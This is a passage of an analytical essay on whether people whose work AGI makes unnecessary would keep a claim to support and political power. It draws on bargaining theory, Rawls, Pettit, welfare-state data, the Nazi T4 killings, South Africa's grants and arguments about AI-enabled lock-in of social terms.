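David Gauthier gave the mutual-advantage view its most systematic modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives moral rules from a bargain that rational people would strike. Each party begins with what it would have without cooperation and claims the most it could get from a deal that still left the others willing to take part. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

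(claim − settlement) ÷ (claim − starting point)

The parties choose the settlement that makes the largest relative concession, the share of its possible gain that a party gives up, as small as possible. Suppose a joint project could add up to 600 to one firm's profits or up to 200 to another's, with a steady trade-off between them. If both concede half, they gain 300 and 100. Any other split would force one of them to concede more than half. Braybrooke (2010) explains in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* that we can also describe this as giving each side the same fraction of what it could have gained, and making that fraction as large as possible.

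Gauthier's rule gives the same answer as Nash's formula when people are dividing a sum of money. So in the toy economy, where AGI cuts the workers' negotiated share of output from 50 per cent to 0.05 per cent, both settlements are fair under Gauthier's rule.

Gauthier did not want anyone to profit from having robbed or enslaved the other side before bargaining began, so he restricted the starting points for bargaining with a condition called the proviso. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes it as a rule that "prohibits worsening the situation of others" except to avoid worsening one's own. I worsen your situation if I leave you worse off than you could expect to be if I weren't there. A slave owner therefore can't treat the slaves' captivity as the starting point for negotiations.

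The proviso forbids making people worse off, but it doesn't require making them better off. An employer who replaces the staff with machines hasn't broken it, because the staff wouldn't have had those jobs without that employer. People do have a claim if the machines take something they could otherwise have used. Suppose they could get 10 each by farming, but data centres take so much land and energy that they can get only 4. Compensation of 6 each would make up the loss. It might save them from starving, but it would give them no share in what the machines produce, however much that was.

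Gauthier accepted that those who can't contribute, including animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities, fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He treated old people differently because they had earned their care by working earlier in life. By that reasoning, a driver who loses a job to a machine at fifty may have a claim to support based on past work, but a grandchild who never had a job would not.

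David Gauthier argued that rational people keep agreements even when they could gain by breaking them. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he called this constrained maximisation, a readiness to cooperate with others who will do the same. Someone known to have this disposition gets offers that a known cheat doesn't. This gives owners a reason to honour a deal they made while they needed workers, but no reason to offer a new one to people who have nothing to trade.

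### Two musicians and the power to harm

A bargain can reward people for the trouble they could cause as well as for what they contribute. In his lecture *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbours who disturb each other's music. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play while the other is quiet. If they can't agree, Luke would prefer silence to both playing at once, but Matthew would prefer both playing. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

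The following scores, which put both men's preferences on a common scale, reproduce that result.

| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 35 | 12 |
| Only Matthew plays | 20 | 40 |
| Neither plays | 10 | 4 |
| Both play | 5 | 8 |

If talks break down, both play. Either man could improve his own evening by stopping, but this would help his neighbour even more, so neither wants to give way first. The stand-off is worth 5 points to Luke and 8 to Matthew. If Matthew gets 26 evenings and Luke gets 17, Luke averages about 26 points and Matthew about 29, which is about 21 more than in the stand-off for each.

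If the piano and trumpet were broken, so that failed talks led to silence, the stand-off would be worth 10 to Luke and 4 to Matthew. Equal gains would then give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, the reverse of the original split, though neither man would enjoy playing any more or less than before. Matthew gets the extra evenings in the original case only because he minds the noise less.

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected to Braithwaite's analysis of bargaining between two musicians who are neighbours, writing that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness". He changed the example so that one neighbour is a violinist who plays sonatas and the other is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether the violinist plays. On Braithwaite's analysis, the drummer may then play whenever he likes, because he loses nothing if they fail to agree. The owners of machines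 that could produce everything without people would be in much the same position.

Rawls did not dispute the mathematics and accepted that it might describe how rational egoists behave. A defender of Braithwaite could argue that Matthew may refuse any division that ignores his advantage, so an arbitrator who wants the agreement to last has to take that advantage into account. This is good practical advice, and it explains why Luke might accept 17 evenings, but it doesn't show that he deserves only 17.

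### Justice without bargaining power

Rawls wanted a way to choose rules without threats influencing the choice. In his 1958 essay, people first agree on the principles by which they will judge each other's complaints. They know that the same principles will bind them later, in circumstances they can't foresee, so nobody can safely propose one that happens to suit them now. He compared their caution to that of someone designing an institution in which an enemy will choose their place.

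In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of society together from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, class or wealth. Someone who doesn't know whether they own the machines or have nothing can't use ownership to get better terms. Rawls thought such people would choose equal basic liberties and allow inequalities of income only where these made the worst-off group as well off as possible. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) cites a passage from late in Rawls's life in which he still held that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

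Rawls's theory may not cover people who don't work. In 1958 he assumed that the people concerned could all cooperate fruitfully and were equal enough in power that none could dominate the others. He later described citizens as people able to cooperate over a complete life, and left severe disabilities to be addressed separately. In 1988 he wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim to public funds. Those surfers could get jobs, but people in a fully automated economy might have no work to refuse, so Rawls's reason for denying the surfers public funds would not apply to them.

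Rawls's early essay suggests another way in which people without jobs still cooperate. He argued that when people restrict their own freedom by following fair rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint in return, which he called the duty of fair play. An unemployed person who respects a factory owner's property is following a rule that makes the owner rich. The owner then has a duty to follow the rules that cost him money, including tax laws. If armed robots guard the factory, the owner may no longer need anybody's restraint, but he would still owe those who had shown it.

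Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, developed Rawls's objection to threats into a general contrast between justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he found it perverse that justice would stop applying when one side became powerless, since people most expect it to apply when inequality is extreme. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he proposed that rules are just if nobody could reasonably reject them, and that a stronger bargaining position doesn't count as a reason to reject them.

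Barry also argued that terms based on relative power are like a truce, which either side has reason to reopen when it gets stronger. If machines gave owners a better fallback every year, the owners could demand new terms every year, and on the mutual-advantage view each new set would be equally just.

Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), rejected the idea that people must be able to contribute to have rights. In subject-centred justice, rights depend on features of the people who hold them, such as their needs, rather than on their ability to help or harm others. He also pointed out that being able to contribute depends partly on how a society organises cooperation. For example, somebody who can't read may contribute fully in a farming village but almost nothing in an office.

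A society that hands every job to machines leaves its workers unable to contribute. The machines' owners could hardly cite this as a reason to owe the workers nothing, since the owners' own decisions caused it. A theory that starts with whoever contributes now gives us no way to judge whether those decisions were fair.

Martha Nussbaum made disability the central test of social contract theories in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that the tradition merges the question of who chooses the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. A person with severe cognitive disabilities may be unable to negotiate a contract, but that is no reason to leave her interests out of it or postpone them until others have settled the main terms. Nussbaum therefore starts from human dignity and asks whether each person can reach a minimum level of ten capabilities, including health, education and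 control over one's surroundings.

Control over one's surroundings includes taking part in political choices, so by Nussbaum's standard a country that fed and housed unemployed people but gave them no political say would still be treating them unjustly. She supports having guardians exercise rights for people who can't do so themselves. People who lost their jobs to machines would still be capable of voting, so the case for keeping their say would be even simpler.

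These philosophers argue that justice gives powerful people reasons to look after those who can't force them to. Defenders of mutual advantage reply that such reasons may not motivate anyone who doesn't already care about justice. Some of these defenders also think self-interest can do more for the powerless than its critics suppose.

### Can self-interest protect people who can't contribute?

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) answers what he calls the Vulnerability Objection, that rules based on mutual advantage would leave the most vulnerable people unprotected. The economist Sugden notes that Vanderschraaf counts people as vulnerable when nothing they do can add to the gains from cooperation. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) describes Vanderschraaf's wider theory as justice as convention, in which the rules are those that self-interested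 people would choose where their interests partly conflict.

His answer uses a game with no fixed end in which able people sometimes give help and sometimes need it, while vulnerable people only ever need it. The able can adopt a convention of helping anyone in need, including vulnerable people, except those who have refused to help others. Somebody who refuses to help a disabled neighbour then loses everyone else's help.

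Suppose ten farmers each gain 5 a year from helping one another with the harvest, and each spends 1 a year supporting two disabled neighbours. A farmer who stops paying saves 1 but loses 5 every year from then on. All ten keep paying out of self-interest, though the disabled neighbours can do nothing to make them.

But a harsher convention would be just as stable. If the farmers agreed to help only each other, each would be better off by 1 a year. This example helps to explain two criticisms that *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates. The first, that mutual advantage can never protect the vulnerable, is wrong because a single possible case refutes it. The second, that it can't guarantee their protection, is right because their protection depends on which convention a society happens to have.

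The same reasoning could work for a whole population. Suppose ten owners have machines that produce 100,000 each a year, and 1,000 other people produce nothing. Giving each of those people 2 a year, twice the old wage, costs each owner 200. If trade with the other nine is worth 1,000 a year to each owner, and they refuse to deal with anyone who stops paying, then an owner who stops saves 200 but loses 1,000. The owners would keep paying for fear of losing each other's trade, so it makes no difference that the people without work outnumber them by a hundred to one.

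But the convention fails if owners no longer need each other. Carvalho's self-sufficient family would lose nothing if others refused to trade with it. Even owners who did need each other could all agree to stop paying, and each would save 200. The farmers have a better reason to keep the kinder rule, because any of them might have an accident, grow old or have a disabled child. Rich owners of machines may think they will probably never need that help, and could insure each other against bad luck without including anyone else.

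The definition of vulnerability is also a problem once machines do everything. An heir who owns a thousand robots doesn't contribute through personal effort either. Only a legal title separates the heir from everyone else, and whether the law should grant that title is a question that a theory of justice must answer. Counting the robots' output as the heir's contribution already assumes an answer.

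Vanderschraaf's argument is therefore more useful for protecting a minority within a society whose members need each other than for protecting nearly everyone from a few people who don't need them. It still shows that powerless people can be safe if the powerful have reasons to hold one another to a rule, even if those reasons don't involve anything the powerless can do.

### When kindness can be withdrawn

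Philip Pettit thinks people can be unfree even if those with power over them never mistreat them. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces this idea to ancient Rome, where the law protected a free person's ability to make a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted. A slave had no such protection, however much freedom the master allowed. Pettit calls this lack of protection domination, and thinks any degree of it makes a person less free.

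He often illustrates this with Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, indulges her, so she can do most of what she likes. But the law lets him overrule her, and she would lose that freedom if his mood changed. She has to keep him happy to go on living as she does, but he doesn't need to please her.

By this test, a generous income could leave people in a weaker position than a modest one. Suppose one country pays everyone 50,000 a year because its ruler is generous, and another pays 20,000 under a law that the courts enforce against the government. People in the first country can buy more, but they have reason to watch what they say about the ruler. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies, who get free schools and hospitals but can't vote out those who provide them, are much closer to the first case.

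A legal right gives no protection if nobody will enforce it. Alaskans couldn't enforce their dividend formula in court, but they could at least vote against the politicians who had cut the payment. If one person commanded the police and decided which court orders they carried out, a constitutional right to an income would still leave everyone dependent on that person's goodwill. Pettit's standard would require limits on whoever commands the machines as well as on whoever pays the benefits.

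No right is perfectly secure, but some are more secure than others, so domination comes in degrees. A large enough group could always combine to abolish a pension, and if that possibility alone counted as domination, everyone would be dominated all the time. A payment that a minister can stop immediately leaves people much more exposed than one that can be stopped only by changing the constitution.

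In 2023 the philosopher Niko Kolodny raised a deeper objection. As Pettit reports it, Kolodny thinks the real wrong is subordination, or being another person's inferior, and that theories of justice should aim at non-subordination instead. The two ideals would lead to different conclusions about a society in which everyone depended equally on a system that no individual controlled, since nobody there would have a superior. A society in which a few owners support everybody else and can stop when they like would violate both ideals, because the people they support would have both a master and a lower rank.

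Kind treatment still has value. Someone who must depend on a master is far better off with a kind one, and a hungry person may sensibly take a gift that could stop next year. But Pettit argues that the gift leaves something wrong between the giver and the receiver. If he is right, people without work would have grounds for complaint even in a comfortable automated economy, before anyone had cut their income.

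### What moral standing can do in practice

Having a valid complaint doesn't give someone the power to enforce it. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and a moral claim without a covenant seems weaker still. But people who have the power to enforce claims have moral beliefs too, and those beliefs can change what they do.

Some people act on behalf of others because they think it is right. In the early 1790s, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain gave up sugar grown by enslaved people in the West Indies, although few of them stood to gain from ending slavery. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Moral conviction contributed to these changes, but so did a large revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32, which alarmed the government before it passed the 1833 law. The terms of abolition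 also closely reflected who held power. Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Animals are an even clearer case, because they can't organise a revolt. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries now restrict how people may treat animals. Yet farmers still keep billions of them in cramped conditions because this makes meat cheaper. Sympathy protects animals much better from pointless cruelty than from treatment that saves money. This precedent would be less worrying than it looks if supporting people without work cost a rich society as little as it does in the toy economy, but it would be a very bad one if people competed with data centres for land and energy.

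Moral standing also gives people grounds for complaint, and complaints can matter even when the person complaining has no leverage. Rawls described situations in which one party is forced to accept something that the other would admit is unjust. Having to admit an injustice is uncomfortable, and the admission can divide a ruling group, embarrass a government in front of its allies or give a judge a reason to rule against it. Barry thought many people want to be able to defend their conduct to others without appealing to their own advantage. A ruler who lacks this desire may still depend on ministers, judges or relatives who have it.

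Shared moral beliefs are most powerful when they help people act together. Suppose a government illegally orders 100 officials to stop paying benefits. An official who refuses alone gets dismissed, but if at least 40 refuse, the government has to back down. Each official may think the order is wrong but still obey because they expect only ten others to refuse. A public court ruling that the payments are due could lead each of them to expect 60 refusals, and then refusing is safe. The ruling works by changing what officials expect their colleagues to do, since it adds no force of its own.

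This kind of coordination can support bad rules as easily as good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that almost any norm can survive if enough people are willing to punish those who break it. Officials in the American South upheld segregation partly because they expected their neighbours and colleagues to uphold it too. Moral argument can help decide which rule people support, but some of them must still be able to refuse. If software paid the benefits, a government could stop them without asking 100 officials, and the people most worth persuading would be the few who could change the software.

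## Who protects people today whose work is not needed?

Governments already pay large sums to people who have no work to withhold. In 2024 about 161 million of roughly 340 million Americans had a job. Most of the rest were children, students, pensioners, disabled people or people looking after relatives. Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, paid almost $1.5 trillion that year, about 5 per cent of national output, to some 68 million people. Across the OECD, governments spend about 21 per cent of national output on pensions, health care and other social benefits.

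In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, an essay in the online magazine The Argument, the American policy writer Matt Bruenig (2026) argues that existing welfare programmes would also work for people who lose their jobs to AI. Americans already go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year. He reasons that capitalist economies pay people for their labour or their capital, and at any given time most people can't supply much of either, so rich countries have had to learn how to support them. These countries tax incomes to fund benefits that don't depend on having a job, and they can limit concentrated wealth through public ownership and taxes on unusually profitable industries.

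Most of those people soon find other work, though, so unemployment benefits have only had to support them between jobs. Paying people for life would cost more and need more political support. Bruenig cites a poll in which 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 per cent favoured direct income support. He is probably right that a rich automated economy could afford to support everyone, but as the magazine's editor says in an introduction, that does not mean governments will do so.

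Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to destitute, disabled and elderly people, and argue that these transfers need not stop when nobody works. A rich person who cheats on taxes today faces courts and inspectors paid for by everyone else's taxes, and the others keep paying because they would face the same courts if they stopped. Vanderschraaf's farmers similarly support their disabled neighbours for fear of losing each other's help.

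Trammell and Ho still understand why people would want a stronger guarantee. Robot owners could hold each other to a similar rule without a government, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Sceptics reply that today's non-workers have protections that a whole population without work would lack. Pensioners paid contributions when they worked, the people who support them expect to grow old too, and nearly everyone without a job has relatives who work. Many non-workers also vote.

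Past contributions protect pensioners less than many of them think. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security for 19 years before the United States deported him in 1956 because he had once belonged to the Communist Party. The government stopped his pension, and in 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that paying contributions had given him no property right to it. Contributions give people a strong moral argument, and few politicians would want to tell millions of retired voters that they had paid for nothing. But nobody could make that argument once the last generation to earn wages had died.

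Workers have a selfish reason to keep pensions going because they expect to grow old. Suppose a worker pays 10 a year for 40 years and then collects 20 a year for 20 years. At the start, the worker expects to pay 400 and receive 400. After 20 years, the worker has only 200 left to pay but still expects to receive 400. Abolishing the scheme then would leave the worker 200 worse off, so support for it should grow as people age. The owner of a large stock of machines might instead pay 1,000 a year for the same pension. That owner will also grow old, but would be much better off without the scheme.

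A government that stopped paying pensions today would enrage the pensioners' children, who drive its trains, collect its taxes and serve in its army. Those children also have money at stake, since many would have to support their parents themselves. If nobody worked, relatives would still care about each other, but they could cause the government less trouble.

People would still have the formal right to vote if their labour became unnecessary, and pensioners today use theirs. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. Children can't vote, and their benefits seem easier to cut. Child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent in 2021, when Congress increased its payments to families, and rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, after the increase lapsed. Both figures come from the official measure that counts such benefits. Children's lack of votes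 may not be the main reason for the rise, since Congress had meant the increase to be temporary and other pandemic aid was ending too. Still, it is hard to imagine Congress letting poverty among the elderly more than double in a year.

Governments expect children to work one day. Money spent on schools comes back later as taxes, so children aren't a pure case of people supported without economic return. Pensioners come closer, although many look after grandchildren so that the parents can work.

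Disabled people have had to fight for much of what they have. In April 1977 about 150 disabled Americans and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination that it had delayed for years. The occupation stopped hardly any production, so their leverage came from public sympathy and from an elected government's reluctance to send police to drag people out of wheelchairs. A population without work could use the same tactic, as long as its rulers still cared about their public image.

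### People whose land is worth more than their labour

Many poor farmers have no pension and no relatives in important jobs. Governments have often assumed that people who leave the land will find work in factories, as many did in nineteenth-century Europe. In *Surplus Populations*, the anthropologist Tania Li criticises the World Bank for assuming, in a 2008 report, that this would eventually happen in every country. It often didn't happen in rural Indonesia, where Li did much of her research. On the island of Sulawesi, highlanders divided up their common land to plant cocoa. Some prospered, but others lost their land and had few jobs to go to, and new factories in China didn't help them.

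In the 2010 article *To Make Live or Let Die?*, Li points out that investors may want a place and its resources but have no use for the people living there. Suppose 200 families grow their own food on 1,000 hectares, and a plantation could farm the same land with 50 workers. The investor gains by removing all the families and hiring workers from at most 50 of them. The others lose the land that fed them and get no work. If they live too far away or lack the skills to compete for the jobs, they don't even hold down the wages of those who are hired, as unemployed workers in a city might. People displaced by data centres that needed their land and energy would be in a similar position.

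Li compares India with Indonesia to ask who would act to keep people alive when their work is not needed, and why. In 2001 Indian campaigners asked the Supreme Court to treat food as a right. The court ordered state governments to serve cooked school lunches, and a 2013 law entitles about two-thirds of Indians to subsidised grain. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed at least half a million people in 1965 and 1966, wiping out the Communist Party and the peasant organisations linked to it. Li argues that the massacre left later generations of displaced people with little protection, because nobody remained to organise on their behalf.

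The contrast between India and Indonesia is only partial. Indonesia has held free elections since 1999 and provides some cash and cheap rice to poor families, while millions of Indian children remain malnourished. The two countries also differ in many other ways. But rural labour was plentiful and easy to do without in both, so the need for it can't explain why India went further in making food a legal right.

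The neglect Li describes can also happen without anyone deciding to cause harm. People without land or wages eat worse, see doctors less and die younger. There is seldom a single event that would lead people to protest in the streets, or a single official for them to blame.

### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany deliberately killed disabled people, partly because they couldn't work. In the foreword to *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust*, edited by Bailer and Wetzel (2019), the historian Yehuda Bauer writes that racism played a role but most documents from the period give economic reasons. The main killing programme later became known as T4, after its address in Berlin. The genealogy organisation JewishGen reproduces the formula that the programme's organisers used at a meeting in October 1939 to decide how many people to kill. For every 1,000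 Germans, ten would need psychiatric treatment, five of those would need hospital care, and one would be killed. In a country of about 70 million people, that meant 70,000 deaths.

The registration form required a detailed account of each patient's productivity, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. Institutions had long put patients to work in their fields and workshops. *Exclusion of adults*, on the Berlin memorial's website T4-Denkmal, reports that patients who worked productively and independently were the most likely to survive, while those who could only glue bags or weave mats were in much greater danger. In March 1941, two of the programme's leaders agreed to kill everyone who couldn't do productive work even inside an asylum.

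Some eminent historians have argued instead that heredity determined who died, but JewishGen rejects this view because of the March agreement. According to the memorial's account, whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference to the selection. Racial ideology may still explain why the regime was willing to kill patients at all, and ability to work never protected everyone. Bauer notes that the Nazis murdered all the Jews in psychiatric hospitals.

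The killing was secret, but people near the gas chambers saw the buses arrive and the chimneys smoke. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned it from the pulpit. He had already reported the planned removal of patients to the police and the state prosecutor as intended murder, and had heard nothing back. He granted that these people might be called unproductive, but asked the congregation, "does this mean that they have lost their right to live?" According to a propaganda official, he also warned mothers that the state would kill sons who came home from the front too badly wounded to be useful.

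That warning gave every family with a soldier a reason to feel threatened. *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*, published by German History in Documents and Images, includes internal letters that show officials were worried. One official wanted to hang the bishop. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, replied that only Hitler could decide this, but feared that hanging him would lose the regime the support of the people of Münster, and probably all of Westphalia, for the rest of the war.

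Hitler ordered a halt to the T4 killings on 24 August, three weeks after the sermon. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *"Euthanasia" Killings*, he was responding only in part to Galen. The programme's staff had already met their target, having killed 70,273 people by their own count. Bauer adds that the war in Russia was going worse than expected and that British bombing had created an urgent need for hospital beds. The letters are therefore better evidence that public anger saved the bishop than that it saved the patients.

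The halt applied only to the centrally organised gassing of adults. Staff continued to kill children, and doctors and nurses elsewhere murdered patients by overdose, starvation and neglect. Bauer estimates that about 30,000 people were killed after the halt, while T4-Denkmal's *Decentralised »euthanasia«* gives a figure of about 90,000. In October 1941 a senior official noted with satisfaction that patients who didn't work were getting much less food than those who did.

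Relatives' objections did not always save a patient. Anna Wödl tried desperately to save her six-year-old son, Alfred, but staff murdered him anyway, according to *Nazi Medicine*, an exhibition by the Austrian resistance archive (DÖW). Bauer says that officials were careful to avoid another scandal and that he knows of no murder against the express demand of close relatives, but Alfred's case suggests that this is too strong. Other relatives did rescue someone, though most of them acted alone. Some patients could not count on their families at all. In 1920, a German doctor asked 200 parents whether they would accept the death of a child whom experts judged incurably "idiotic", and 119 of the 162 who replied said yes.

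After the halt, T4 staff went on killing concentration camp prisoners whom the SS considered too ill to work, and hospitals later began killing foreign forced labourers who fell sick. These victims had no relatives whose loyalty the regime valued. Galen seems to have acted from conviction, but his sermon alarmed Goebbels because it reached soldiers' families in an industrial region during a war. A government with automated factories and an automated army could have hanged him at much less risk.

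### South Africa's social grants

South Africa supports millions of people whose labour is in little demand. Nearly a third of those who want a job can't find one. Around 2015, the government paid grants to 30 per cent of the population, mainly elderly and disabled people and women with children, according to the Basic Income Earth Network. By 2025 more than 40 per cent received a grant, including many unemployed adults.

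The title of Ferguson's book comes from the proverb that it is better to teach a man to fish than to give him one. Devpolicy's *Social welfare schemes more than just giving a man a fish* (2015) explains that Ferguson objects to a "politics of production", in which development aims mainly to get poor people into productive work. Training doesn't help if nobody is hiring. According to Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* (2017), he sees a grant as a "rightful share" rather than a gift, charity or payment for something. On this view, citizens have a claim on their country's wealth because they belong to it, much as shareholders collect dividends without working for the company. Alaskans often defend their oil dividend in the same way.

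A claim based on membership in a society would survive the end of necessary work better than one based on contributions, since people would still be members. But South Africa has followed Ferguson's principle only in part. Until 2020, healthy adults of working age got almost nothing for themselves, even if they had no hope of finding a job. Most grants went to people who were not expected to work, much as in Europe.

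The exception came with the pandemic, when the government introduced a monthly payment of 350 rand for unemployed adults. It let the payment end in April 2021. In July, more than 350 people died in riots and looting after the former president Jacob Zuma went to prison. Within weeks the government brought the payment back, and it has renewed it ever since. It may have acted partly out of fear that desperate unemployed people would riot again, though people had also lost their incomes in a new wave of COVID-19 that winter.

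South Africans without work also have votes and a constitutional right to social security. In 2004 the Constitutional Court relied on that right to give a group of Mozambicans who had settled permanently in the country access to grants. Most foreigners on temporary permits still can't claim. Membership of a society protects only the people it counts as members, and the Gulf states don't count their migrant workers.

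The grants are also small. In 2025 the child grant was 560 rand a month, well below the official estimate of what it costs one person to eat enough. In *Give James Ferguson a fish*, Nilsen (2021) finds the book's account of global development analytically flawed and calls for a more ambitious project than its admirers have taken from it. Ferguson's principle explains why people should get a share, but a government could accept it and still make the share tiny.

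### What separates the protected from the abandoned

| Group | Can they vote? | Do they have relatives or allies whom the government needs? | Do the people who pay expect to need the same help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large, secure payments |
| Children in rich democracies | No, but their parents can | Yes | No, but many have children | Schooling and care; less secure cash |
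| Disabled people in rich democracies | Mostly | Often | Some do | Support, often after a struggle |
| South Africans on grants | Mostly | Some do | Some do | Small, lasting payments |
| Displaced highlanders in Sulawesi | Yes | Few | No | Little help |
| Psychiatric patients in Nazi Germany | Not in free elections | Some did | Soldiers' families began to fear it | Mass murder |

Moral standing can't explain these differences, because everyone in the table has it equally. The groups differed in whether powerful people recognised that standing and how much those people stood to lose by ignoring it. The vote clearly helps, but the Indonesian highlanders have had it for more than twenty years and gained little from it. They are few and poorly organised, and Indonesian politicians can win without them. Pensioners benefit from their large numbers, their working children and the generation that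 will follow them into retirement, so we can't tell how they would do with only one of these advantages.

Scarcity added to the harm done to the two groups that fared worst. The highlanders lived on land that others could farm more profitably, and the German patients occupied beds and ate food that the regime wanted for the war. Pensioners cost far more money, but nobody wants their houses badly enough to drive them out. Groups with few allies seem to be in most danger when they have or use something that others want, so cheap land and energy would matter more after automation than high total output.

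If nobody's work were needed, people without work would lose the help of relatives whose work is needed, and much of the support from people who pay because they expect to be in the same position later. But they would be stronger in numbers than any group in the table, because they would be almost the whole electorate. The T4 organisers picked out one German in a thousand, and the highlanders are a tiny minority in a country of more than 280 million. A party that promised to support people without necessary work wouldn't have to ask most of its voters to pay for somebody else.

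## Would the terms be fixed from the moment human labour stopped mattering?

A party that won an election by promising to support people whose work was no longer needed could keep its promise only if the terms of the social contract could still change. People who doubt that the terms could change tend to confuse two nearly opposite predictions. One is that the terms freeze and nobody can alter them, perhaps not even the people in charge. The other is that the terms erode because people can no longer make anyone provide the pension or the free election they expected. A third possibility is that the terms stay open, and elections, courts and quarrels among the powerful keep changing who gets what.

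Freezing the terms takes very strong enforcement, because somebody has to hold the rules in place for generations against everyone who would like different ones. If enforcement is too weak, the terms erode. A pension of 30 a year would still be 30 after a century if the terms were frozen, whatever had happened to prices, but if they eroded it might fall to 25 after a few years and to nothing after twenty.

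Some terms could stay fixed while others erode in the same country. A government could protect every title to land and shares while letting pensions lapse, because police enforce the rules that their commanders care about. Many gloomy forecasts describe this combination.

### Wealth that turns into rank

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that who owns what would become fixed. Talent is hard to buy at present, they say, because an investor who wants a brilliant engineer has to recognise one, reach them before other investors do, and offer something better than work the engineer may already love. So talented people without money can command high pay, or start a company that beats a richer one. Once AI does the work better, anyone who can pay for the computing power can copy the best system as often as they like. An investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without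 having to look for founders.

Other ways to rise in society would close too. AI would outdo human scientists, and machines might produce so many ideas that any one person's would go unnoticed. Politics could stay open longest, since voters probably want human politicians, and politicians write the rules. But Drago and Laine doubt that politicians would equalise wealth. They cite *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, which attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Whoever owned a lot at the transition would therefore keep a permanent advantage, and a powerful person in the distant future might owe their position entirely to an ancestor who worked for an AI company. The ranking of countries could become fixed in the same way.

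This explains well why people who start with nothing would stay there, but it is less convincing about why the rich would keep their ranking among themselves. Suppose one family starts with ten times the wealth of another but spends more of its income, so that its fortune grows by 2 per cent a year and the other's by 5 per cent. The second family overtakes the first in about 80 years. A family that has to spend its whole allowance could not catch up with either of them, because it would have nothing to invest.

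The argument also assumes that property law will stay the same. Wealth gives permanent rank only while the law protects it, and voters can change the law. Britain taxed the largest estates at 80 per cent in the 1950s, though Scheidel would attribute that to the war. Drago and Laine allow for one exception, a new political movement that spreads quickly, perhaps because people without jobs have time for politics. For the distribution of property to stay fixed, something would have to stop such a movement from ever winning.

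### Rules that machines could keep

No government so far has managed to fix its rules for good. Rulers die and their successors want different things, officials bend orders, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow governments. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) goes through these causes of change and argues that AGI could remove nearly all of them.

An AI system doesn't age, so it needs no successor. It can store its instructions exactly, because computers can correct errors in stored data. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a rule, and each has a one in a thousand chance of picking up an error each year. If the computer compares the copies every year and goes with the majority, the chance that the rule changes is about three in a million per year, and more copies would cut it much further. If the copies were kept in many places, the rule would survive a fire or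 an earthquake.

Written rules still need somebody to interpret them, and interpretations drift. Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping an unaltered copy of the original AI and consulting it about hard cases, as if a court could ask a constitution's writers what they had meant. AI police could deal with rebels. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

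They say this would be feasible, but they don't predict it. It requires AI that reliably does what its designers intended. It also requires either one dominant power or an agreement among those who hold most of the world's economic and military strength, because rival countries would otherwise have to keep adapting to each other.

None of these conditions depends much on whether people work. A government could automate its police and make its rules permanent while it still needed nurses and electricians. An economy could also run without human labour for decades while several countries competed and no institution was strong enough to make any terms permanent. So the end of necessary labour would not itself fix the terms, though it might remove one source of resistance to people who wanted to fix them.

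### A promise of 30 and a loss of 8

The terms could erode simply because a promise had become easy to break. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have studied it most closely in wars. Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist explanations for war* that fighting is destructive and risky, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer. He found two main reasons why rational governments fail to reach one. They may hide how strong or determined they are, as firms and unions do before a strike. Or they may recognise a good settlement but reject it because one of them would have a strong incentive to break it later.

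Daron Acemoglu applied this to politics within a country in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). A court can hold two companies to a contract, but no outside body can hold a government to a deal with its citizens, because the government controls the police who would have to enforce it. A ruler may therefore reject a reform that would make the country richer, since the winners can't credibly promise to compensate a ruler who has given up power.

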